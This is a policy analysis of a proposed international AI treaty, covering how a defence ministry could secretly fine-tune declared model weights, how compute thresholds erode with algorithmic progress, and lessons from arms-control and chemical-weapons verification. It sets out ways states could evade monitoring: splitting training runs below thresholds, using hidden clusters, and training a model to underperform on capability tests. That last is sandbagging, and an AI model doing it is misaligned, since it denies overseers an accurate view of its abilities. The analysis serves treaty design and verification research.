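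Presidents Trump and Xi then met in Shenzhen on 19 November. China's account of the meeting included a promise of more cooperation on AI, but the leaders announced no major breakthrough, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). No written statement from the talks included this understanding, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, and neither government has explained how anyone would monitor it, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*. The understanding concerns how armed forces use AI and creates no duty to report stolen weights.

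UDN, a Taiwanese news site, reported in *中美人工智慧對話 登場* that the formal dialogue was to follow on 27 November. Neither side appears to have published any result.

Even with agreed thresholds, weight theft would be awkward to report through this channel. If American officials suspected that China had stolen a model, reporting the theft to Beijing would reveal that they had noticed. Both governments would have more reason to share warnings about a criminal group, since it might attack either of them. If the ministry had taken the weights from a company in its own country, its government would have nothing to gain by telling its main rival.

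## Can a treaty tolerate unmonitored military fine-tuning?

A treaty can probably tolerate small military fine-tuning runs for a few years if it aims to prevent AI systems more capable than today's. If it aims to stop rivals from gaining a military advantage, it can't safely ignore these runs, because a specialised model could matter a great deal in cyber operations. If it aims to keep dangerous abilities from spreading, what happens to the adapted weights matters more than the training.

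MIRI's draft treaty mainly aims to prevent superintelligence. Scher and colleagues add that a halt would also help against misuse and instability between states. However, a rule designed to prevent superintelligence may do little about either.

### What each aim requires

A treaty meant to prevent more capable systems has to stop large gains in general ability. The ministry's run increases the example model's training compute by one part in 200,000, so the result should have about the same general ability as the model the state declared. MIRI distinguishes preventing superintelligence from freezing AI at its present level. Someone worried about job losses might prefer a freeze, which would leave less room for small runs because even a modest gain in one skill would go against its aim.

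Limiting military advantage means limiting what one side can do relative to the other. A model that is ordinary by the standards of the whole field could still give one side an advantage if it were fine-tuned on detailed information about the other side's networks. The training data would be secret, and the amount of compute used would be a poor measure of the training's value.

A treaty meant to keep dangerous AI capabilities from spreading could tolerate unmonitored military fine-tuning if it controlled transfers and required good security. A ministry that fine-tunes a model on its closed network hasn't passed those capabilities to anyone. They would spread if the ministry gave the model to an ally, or if a thief took a version that no longer refuses dangerous requests.

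### The case for tolerance

Small fine-tuning runs on text do little for general ability, and the tests described earlier found mostly modest gains on military subjects. A ban on them would bring inspectors into the most secret parts of a state's armed forces for little benefit. States have resisted far less intrusive checks. The Congressional Research Service's *Monitoring and Verification in Arms Control* (2011) reports that Washington and Moscow both wanted the checks in their new nuclear treaty to interfere less with military operations. Some American critics still feared that the treaty would reveal too much to Russia.

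Negotiators have left activities out of treaties when they couldn't agree on how to check them. The Limited Test Ban Treaty of 1963 banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, but not underground. One reason, according to the Congressional Research Service, was that the United States and the Soviet Union couldn't agree on the number of inspections. In 1974, they agreed to cap underground tests at 150 kilotons, which left smaller tests legal. A compute threshold that exempts small training runs is a similar compromise.

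A rule that nobody can check may also do harm. The Foreign Service Journal (2009) warns that states are less likely to develop other defences if they wrongly believe a treaty has removed a threat, and that they have a reason to cheat if cheating can't be detected. If the treaty banned all military fine-tuning, a government that obeyed would be at a disadvantage against one that didn't. A commenter on MIRI's explanation of its thresholds argues that enforcement would be impractical if someone could build superintelligence itself with 10²⁰ FLOP, or 27 hours on one H100, and so thinks any plan should avoid depending on enforcement.

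AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* argues that inspectors who work alongside staff at laboratories and data centres could make unapproved training runs extremely hard to hide. That is plausible for large runs at sites the inspectors know about, but the ministry needs only two servers for fine-tuning, and it could keep them somewhere else.

### The case against

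Many small fine-tuning runs can together use a large amount of compute. At the speed assumed earlier, an unregistered cluster of 16 H100s performs about 2 × 10²³ FLOP in a year, twice what MIRI's draft allows for a single post-training run. Pistillo and Villalobos estimated that fine-tuning needs 14.4% of the original compute to produce a measurable general gain. For the example model, that is 6.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which would take one such cluster 34 years, though 34 clusters could do it in one. Scher and colleagues price each cluster at $500,000, so the chips would cost about $17 million. Networking the clusters would break the treaty, but inspectors would have to find them to enforce it.

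Better training methods would shorten the 34 years considerably. Suppose that methods become three times as efficient each year and that the improvement applies fully to post-training. In terms of the first year's methods, one cluster's work over four years would then be:

(2 × 10²³) × (1 + 3 + 9 + 27) = 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP

That is more than the 14.4%. At sixfold progress, the cluster would pass it in three years. These assumptions are generous, since training on one skill can damage another and some runs will fail. Even so, tolerating each small run doesn't guarantee that the total effect will be small.

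Rivals are also likely to suspect the worst. Ifft (2014), in *Verification Lessons Learnt from Strategic Arms Reductions*, distinguishes monitoring, which gathers information, from verification, which is a political judgement about whether a state has complied. That judgement depends heavily on what each side thinks the other wants. The Congressional Research Service describes how American officials in the Cold War imagined elaborate ways for the Soviet Union to cheat. In 2002, Defense Secretary Donald Rumsfeld saw no need for detailed checks in a new treaty with Russia because he thought neither side had an interest in evading it. With military AI, both sides have an obvious interest in a better model, and neither could see how much fine-tuning the other had done. Each might therefore tune its own models more aggressively as a precaution, even if the other had done very little.

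*The Verification Issue*, from the Heritage Foundation, a conservative American think tank, disputes the assumption that small violations don't matter. It argues that Soviet violations were often militarily significant, and cites a new intercontinental missile, the SS-25, and a missile-tracking radar. The radar clearly broke the treaty on missile defences, but analysts disagreed about whether it would have helped shoot down American missiles. It can be hard to tell whether a breach gives a military advantage, even when it involves a building that satellites can photograph.

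The most serious objection is that a specialised model may be decisive without being more capable in general. In cyber operations, a model trained on a rival's equipment might break into systems that the declared model couldn't. A model specialised in AI research could help its owner discover better training methods and build a more capable system with less compute, which would threaten even a treaty concerned only with superintelligence. MIRI thinks it plausible that AI systems could carry out frontier AI research on their own within a couple of years, and warns that if this ability spread, limits on research would be harder to verify. No published experiment shows that a run as small as the ministry's could produce either kind of model. The objection is stronger for larger reinforcement learning runs that are split up so that each part stays below the monitoring threshold.

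### Could inspectors find out in time?

Arms control has a standard for how much undetected cheating a treaty can accept. The Congressional Research Service describes the general test as whether a state can detect a militarily significant violation in time to respond and offset the threat. In 1988, the American negotiator Paul Nitze defended the treaty on intermediate-range missiles by telling the Senate he had "high confidence, not perfect confidence" that the Soviet Union couldn't deploy a militarily meaningful force without the United States getting some indication of it. Reagan administration officials called their standard "effective verification" and wanted it to cover lesser violations too, because unpunished cheating was politically damaging. In testimony, however, they applied much the same test as their predecessors.

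Inspectors have time to detect a missile force because a state has to build the missiles, base them and train crews. The ministry can finish its training run in about ten hours and copy the resulting model in minutes, so inspectors are very unlikely to detect the training before the ministry has a usable model. They can still meet the standard if the ministry needs longer to gain a significant advantage, so a treaty needs to define "significant".

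A reasonable definition would have two parts. The adapted model must let its owner do something to a rival's forces or essential services that the declared model couldn't do, on a scale that could affect the outcome of a crisis. The rival must also be unable to match or defend against it in the time available. The table applies this definition to four possible models.

| What the adapted model does better | Significant? | Time before it gives an advantage | Possible response |
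|---|---|---|---|
| Answers questions about doctrine | No | A day | Tune a similar model |
| Analyses intelligence reports | Only with heavy use and better judgements | Probably months | Improve secrecy; expand own analysis |
| Breaks into defended military networks | Yes, if it works against many important systems | Possibly days after training | Repair or disconnect systems, if warned |
| Finds better ways to train AI | Yes, if it greatly speeds up development | Probably months | Stop the next large run; tighten thresholds |

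On this definition, inspectors could miss the ministry's text run without a serious loss. Fine-tuning is cheap for the rival too, so it could match a doctrine assistant within days, but only if it had its own frontier model.

Cyber operations are the hardest case. The arms control analyst Allan Krass argues that a state cheating to gain a military edge needs a violation that is militarily substantial and stays secret until the state uses the new capability. A hacking model fits that description well, because its owner loses much of the benefit once the other side fixes the weaknesses the model found. The first clear sign of a violation might be an attack. Training could give some warning if it needed much reinforcement learning, because the run estimated earlier would occupy an unregistered cluster for 95 to 380 days. That is long enough for information to leak, but inspectors couldn't count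 on a leak.

Much of a model's hacking ability may already be in its declared weights. In AISI's tests, general models could complete long simulated attacks when they had enough tokens. Where that is true, a ban on military fine-tuning would remove only part of the threat, and a rival would need to strengthen its networks whether or not the ban worked.

Detection also has to lead to a response. The Heritage Foundation's *A Positive Compliance Regime for the INF Treaty* quotes the strategist Fred Iklé, who wrote in 1961 that discovery deters a violator only if the violator fears losing more from the victim's reaction than it gained from the violation. The Carnegie Endowment (2010) likewise treats enforcement as a harder problem than verification. A state caught with a forbidden missile can destroy it in front of inspectors, but a state that deletes a forbidden model can't prove that it has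 no other copy. The victim's practical choices would be to match the model, impose sanctions or leave the treaty.

### How quickly do thresholds go out of date?

If the compute needed for a given level of ability falls by a factor of r each year, a level that takes 10²⁴ FLOP today will take 10²² FLOP after:

t = log(100) ÷ log(r)

If the compute needed to train a model of a given capability falls threefold each year, it will fall a hundredfold in about 4.2 years. If it falls sixfold each year, this will take about 2.6 years. A model as capable as one that MIRI's draft treaty would now ban could then be trained without a report.

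The true rate is very uncertain. Scher and colleagues take their threefold figure from research published in 2024. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) lists three estimates, all between about threefold and fourfold. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives a range of twofold to sixfold.

Newer work suggests faster progress. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) combines results from 38 tests to put 179 models on a single scale of ability. It uses three families of Llama models to estimate how much ability rises with compute, then attributes the remaining improvement at the frontier to better methods and data. Its central estimate is sixfold a year, but using only the newest Llama family gives twentyfold. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) found that the least compute anyone had needed to reach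 a given level of ability fell by a factor of 16 to 60 a year between 2023 and 2025. It forecasts a fall of about twentyfold in the following year. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* reviews published estimates ranging from 1.1 to 300 times a year and gives a best guess of ten.

| Estimate | Annual fall in compute needed | Years from 10²⁴ to 10²² FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | 3 times | 4.2 |
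| Ho and colleagues | 6 times (range 1 to 50) | 2.6 (1.2 to never) |
| Epoch AI | 10 times (80% interval 2 to 50) | 2.0 (1.2 to 6.6) |
| MIRI, forecast for one year | 20 times (80% interval 2 to 200) | 1.5 (0.9 to 6.6) |

The last row assumes that a one-year forecast would hold beyond that year, which is doubtful. The estimates also measure different things, since the threefold figure covers pre-training up to 2023 and the sixtyfold figure includes post-training. All the estimates depend on tests that developers may have trained their models to pass. Epoch AI adds that too little public data exists to work out a trend for post-training, which matters most for the ministry's run.

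Some of the measured algorithmic progress may not help small training runs at all. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) argues that many efficiency gains come from using a few innovations at ever larger scale. Epoch AI reports that in the paper's experiments, a modern design was 6.3 times as efficient as an older one at 10¹⁵ FLOP and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10¹⁶ FLOP. If that pattern holds, limiting the size of training runs would also limit the gains from better methods. But the experiments used runs far smaller than any in the treaty, so they are a weak basis for relaxing a threshold.

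MIRI's draft would slow the decline by banning research into better methods. Inspectors would also check that runs above 10²² FLOP used only approved techniques, but nobody would check the code of smaller runs. MIRI accepts that it is betting that 10²⁴ FLOP isn't enough for superintelligence with the methods known before the agreement, and that secret research won't make 10²² enough. A single discovery could prove either assumption wrong. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, cut the compute needed by a factor of 7.2, equivalent to about two years of ordinary progress.

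A research ban might also miss progress from better data. Epoch AI thinks much of the improvement comes from better data, including text written by other models. DistilBERT, an early student model trained by distillation, kept 97% of its teacher's ability with 3% of the teacher's training compute. States could still use their existing frontier models as teachers.

Fine-tuning may therefore not remain the ministry's main loophole. At the threefold yearly progress estimated earlier, 10²² FLOP would be enough to match the example model after about eight years. At sixfold, this would take 4.7 years, and at tenfold, 3.7. The ministry could then build the whole model on a small cluster in under three weeks, without ever having had a declared model.

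### Would the proposed remedies work?

Cumulative counting would help a treaty against superintelligence, because developers would gain nothing by splitting a large run into permitted pieces. The count could give more weight to recent training to allow for progress. If training became three times as efficient each year, 10²² FLOP in the third year would count as 9 × 10²² in first-year terms. But cumulative counting relies on records of very small runs, and it would do little to preserve a military balance, since one short run might be enough to upset it.

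Lowering the thresholds over time addresses progress directly, but they would soon cover ordinary computing. If MIRI's monitoring threshold fell threefold each year, it would drop below the ministry's run of 2.4 × 10²⁰ FLOP after 3.4 years, or after about two years if it fell sixfold annually. The largest unregistered cluster would have to shrink at the same rate. At threefold a year, it would go from 16 H100s to one in about two and a half years. MIRI already doubts that anyone could reliably monitor clusters of 16, and it set the reporting threshold high enough that hobbyists wouldn't cross it by accident. Scher and colleagues warn that continued progress would eventually make consumer computers dangerous.

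The procedure for lowering thresholds is also a weakness. Under the draft, the head of the technical body can change them immediately in an emergency, but the change lapses after thirty days unless the Executive Council approves it. The United States and China can each veto that approval, so either could keep open a gap it was using. An automatic schedule would avoid this, but negotiators would have to choose a rate from estimates that differ by more than a factor of ten.

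Capability tests directly measure a model's abilities, which the other two remedies only estimate. The usual objection is that nobody can test a model before training it, but this is less of a problem when the new model is a small modification of one that inspectors have already tested. MIRI's draft lets the technical body pause a monitored run if it finds worrying abilities. A treaty could require tests of every declared derivative, especially for hacking and AI research abilities.

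The ministry would still decide which derivatives to declare. It could submit a harmless version, leave out a correction file, or train the model to do badly on the test. Rivals would also learn something valuable about its weapons from a high hacking score, so even an honest ministry would have a reason to refuse the test.

The agency could avoid some of these problems by testing how far the declared parent model can be adapted. Its engineers would fine-tune a copy in a secure facility, using as much compute as the treaty leaves unmonitored, and measure how much it improved at hacking or AI research. They wouldn't need to see the ministry's version. If they produced a militarily significant ability, the monitoring threshold would be too high for that model. A failure to produce one would be less conclusive, because the ministry may have secret data and better scoring than the agency can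 obtain.

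## Would rules on custody and use end purpose-blindness?

A treaty can cover derivatives and custody and still be purpose-blind, because the same rules can apply to a defence ministry and a hospital. The records kept under those rules may still reveal what a model is for. A ban on particular uses would end purpose-blindness, because checking whether a state has complied requires examining what it used the model to do.

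### Three meanings of purpose-blindness

People can mean three things when they call a rule purpose-blind:

- a blind trigger: whether the rule applies depends on a measurable fact, such as training compute
- equal duties: everyone to whom the rule applies has to do the same things
- undisclosed purpose: inspectors can check compliance without learning what the model is for

A rule can have one of these features without the others. The trigger in MIRI's draft treaty doesn't depend on a training run's purpose, but inspectors of a monitored run can see the training data, which would often reveal the purpose. By contrast, a state can use the nuclear procedure for withdrawing material from safeguards only for a military purpose, but the IAEA doesn't learn what the military activity involves.

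The agency needs a purpose-blind trigger, because otherwise a state could exempt a model by calling it military. The ministry cares most about keeping the model's purpose secret. If a new rule exposes that purpose, the agency can still apply the rule, but the state has less reason to sign the treaty.

### Registering derivatives

A treaty could require states to register every change to a declared model's weights. A hospital that trained the example model on X-ray reports would then file hashes just as the ministry would, and neither would have to explain its work. An unregistered version would be a breach whatever its purpose, so inspectors who found one wouldn't need to prove that it was for military use. This is a considerable advantage over a rule that covers only military versions.

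The register could still give the ministry away. The state could avoid naming the ministry by filing all its forms through one national office under serial numbers, but other details are harder to hide. Suppose that 5% of registered versions are military, and that 90% of those run at sites with no internet connection, compared with 2% of civilian versions. If an inspector learns that a version runs at such a site, the probability that it is military is:

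(0.05 × 0.9) ÷ (0.05 × 0.9 + 0.95 × 0.02) ≈ 0.70

One routine entry has raised the probability from 5% to 70%. If 30% of civilian versions also ran at isolated sites, perhaps because banks and hospitals wanted the protection, the probability would rise only to 14%. These percentages are invented, but they show that the ministry can't protect its secret without civilian users whose entries look like its own.

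### Logging copies and measuring use

A duty to log every copy can also apply to everyone. The example model fits on a server with eight H100s, so a commercial site with 100,000 chips could run up to 12,500 copies, and nearly all of its log would be routine. The ministry's log would be much shorter, so a burst of activity would stand out.

The same duty would burden the ministry far more than the company. The company's software could write the log automatically, while the ministry would have to accept foreign checks on a classified network. The ministry would probably ask for an exemption, and exempting military copies would make the trigger depend on purpose again. This is the most likely way for an extension to end purpose-blindness. The rule doesn't require an exemption, but negotiators might concede one to get the treaty signed.

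Rules on use can also have a purpose-blind trigger if they apply above a set amount of use. A treaty could require a declaration from anyone who runs a covered model on more than a trillion tokens a day, whether to answer customers or to read intercepted messages. The ministry's billion tokens a day would be a thousandth of that. A limit low enough to include the ministry would also cover many ordinary businesses.

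Enforcing a ban on a particular use requires determining the purpose of that use. Suppose a treaty forbids states from using a covered model to choose military targets. The model might produce the same list of damaged bridges for an air force or for engineers planning repairs. A sealed program could scan the logs and report to inspectors only whether it had found a forbidden use, but it would still have to determine what the list was for. A defence ministry could also get the list from the model and choose the targets with other software.

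### How the Chemical Weapons Convention handles purpose

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, bans chemicals according to their purpose, but its inspections mostly don't depend on purpose. Under the "general purpose criterion" in Article II, any toxic chemical, or ingredient for making one, is a chemical weapon unless its owner intends it for a permitted purpose and the types and quantities fit that purpose. Permitted purposes include industry, medicine, protection against chemical weapons and law enforcement. Armed forces may also use a poisonous rocket fuel, because they don't use its toxicity as a weapon. The definition also covers chemicals invented after governments signed the convention.

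Inspectors can't check the intentions of the whole chemical industry, so routine verification relies largely on three lists of chemicals, called schedules. Schedule 1 contains nerve agents such as sarin, which have almost no peaceful use, and a state may hold no more than one tonne of Schedule 1 chemicals in total for permitted purposes. Schedule 2 includes thiodiglycol, which is used to make both inks and mustard gas. Schedule 3 includes phosgene, which manufacturers use in large amounts to make plastics. States must declare plants that make more than 30 tonnes of a Schedule 3 chemical in a year. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) checks these declarations and can routinely inspect sites that make more than 200 tonnes.

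Quantity can also be evidence of intent. A laboratory might need a few grams of sarin to test an antidote, but it has no use for 500 kilograms.

Any member can also request a challenge inspection of a site in another member state, including a military base. The inspected state has no right to refuse, but it can protect its secrets through "managed access", which lets it cover equipment, remove papers, shut down computers and restrict chemical analysis to whether listed chemicals or their breakdown products are present. If it withholds access to something, it must make every reasonable effort to settle the inspectors' concern in another way. An AI treaty could copy the restriction on analysis by allowing a sealed comparison of weights that shows only whether a model was derived from a declared one.

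By July 2023, the OPCW had verified the destruction of every stockpile that the convention's members had declared, more than 72,000 tonnes in total. The convention's failures mostly involved chemicals missing from its lists or members' declarations.

Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013 and gave up about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals. Investigators from the United Nations and the OPCW later concluded that Syrian forces had dropped chlorine from helicopters in 2014 and 2015 and used sarin in 2017, which Syria denied. The sarin suggested that Syria had hidden part of its programme or restarted it. Chlorine isn't on any of the convention's schedules, because water treatment and industry use so much of it. It became a chemical weapon when soldiers decided to use it as one, and routine inspections weren't designed to detect that decision.

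In 2018, attackers poisoned a former Russian spy with a Novichok nerve agent in Salisbury, England. Britain blamed Russia, which denied involvement. Novichok agents weren't on the schedules either, and members added them only in 2019. The general purpose criterion had already made them illegal as weapons, so the gap was only in verification.

Members have also disagreed about what counts as a permitted purpose. In 2002, Russian forces pumped an anaesthetic gas into a Moscow theatre to end a siege, and more than 120 hostages died. Members didn't decide until 2021, over Russia's opposition, that law enforcement doesn't justify spraying such chemicals. No member is known to have requested a challenge inspection, so managed access at short notice remains largely untested.

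An AI treaty could likewise ban certain uses in broad terms and have inspectors check compute, copies and derivatives. But general-purpose models are much more like chlorine, which has many civilian uses, than sarin, which has almost none. The same weights can serve both civilian and military purposes, and inspectors couldn't distinguish these by counting copies, because a hospital and a defence ministry would each need only one. They would have to look for evidence in the training data or in software that connects the model to a weapon. A ministry would conceal this evidence first under managed access, which lets an inspected site shield sensitive material.

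### What Trump and Xi agreed in November 2026

The reported understanding between Presidents Trump and Xi on military AI is a rule on use, with no provision for verification. The account of it comes from an interview that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent gave CNBC on 20 November, the day after the Shenzhen meeting. A Reuters report in The Straits Times quotes him saying both that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes and that "no major military operation" should begin without a human. A commander who let a model direct a minor strike on its own would violate the first statement but not the second.

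At the White House that day, Trump said he and Xi would set up "joint guardrails" on AI but gave no details of their content or timing, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026).

China has confirmed less. According to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), Xi said that the two countries should work together to guard against AI's safety risks and ensure that it always remains under human control. Xinhua's Chinese-language account of the meeting presents the same statement as Xi's view of what the countries should do, and doesn't mention military decisions. By contrast, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) says that the two sides agreed to draw up an action plan for their relationship.

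The wording on human control wasn't new either. War on the Rocks quotes a very similar line from China's account of the September summit, so the November wording is weak evidence that Beijing had accepted a new military rule. China may have agreed in private, but it has apparently neither confirmed nor denied Bessent's account in public.

Even if both governments confirmed the understanding, they would still have to define its terms. TechRadar notes that they have yet to decide which operations are "major" and how much human participation is enough. An officer who approves 300 targets in a ten-hour shift has two minutes for each, yet the records would show a human decision every time. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that without clear limits, commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on machine recommendations. To check for this, inspectors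 would need records of the model's advice, the orders that followed and the time between them, which few armed forces would show to a rival.

The two countries agreed on a narrower rule in 2024, when they affirmed the need for human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. That rule has no inspections either, but it covers only one decision, so there is less room to dispute its scope.

War on the Rocks argues that voluntary measures between rivals can give early warning when one side departs from shared expectations. That works only if the other side can see the departure. It would see none by the ministry, which could fine-tune the declared model in secret, keep any number of copies and still obey the rule by having an officer approve each major operation.

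### Four ways to design the treaty

A treaty could respond to secret military adaptation in four ways, which differ in how much purpose-blindness they keep:

| Design | Blind trigger? | Equal duties? | Can purpose stay undisclosed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute only | Yes | Yes | Mostly, unless inspectors see the training data |
| Compute, derivatives and custody, for all users | Yes | Yes | Partly, because the records give clues |
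| Prohibited uses | No | No | No |
| Declared military withdrawal | No | No | The agency learns that a copy is military, but not its task |

A treaty based on training compute alone works best when its aim is to prevent much more capable systems. It also places few demands on armed forces. Its main weakness is that once the state has declared the example model, the ministry is free to copy, adapt and run it without telling anyone.

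Covering derivatives and applying custody rules to all users would work best for models trained after the treaty takes effect, because a single file found outside the monitored sites would then prove a breach. The main weakness is political. The defence ministries with the most to hide have the strongest reason to refuse the same monitoring as companies, and their refusal would leave a large gap in the system.

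A list of prohibited uses addresses the harm directly and also applies to published and stolen models, which custody rules can't control. It would be most useful for a few narrowly defined acts that leave evidence, such as a cyberattack on a hospital, but investigators would still have to show who was responsible and whether a covered model was involved. Its main weakness is that most military uses happen on closed networks and leave no evidence that outsiders can see.

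Under declared withdrawal, the agency would stop monitoring a copy of the example model once the state had declared it for military use, and wouldn't ask about its task. This would work best for a state that accepts custody of its civilian models but won't admit inspectors to its military networks. Rivals would know which model the ministry had, and keeping an undeclared military copy would still be a breach. States' duties would be openly unequal, to make states with powerful armed forces more likely to join.

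The main weakness of withdrawal is that the agency could no longer count the copies or derivatives the ministry made. A state would also give up nothing by withdrawing a model, since the company could go on selling the same one, whereas nuclear fuel withdrawn for a submarine can't run a civilian power station. Without a limit, a state could withdraw every model it declared. Negotiators could cap the number of models or the computing power that runs them, but to enforce the second cap, inspectors would have to count chips at the military sites that withdrawal was meant to keep closed to them.
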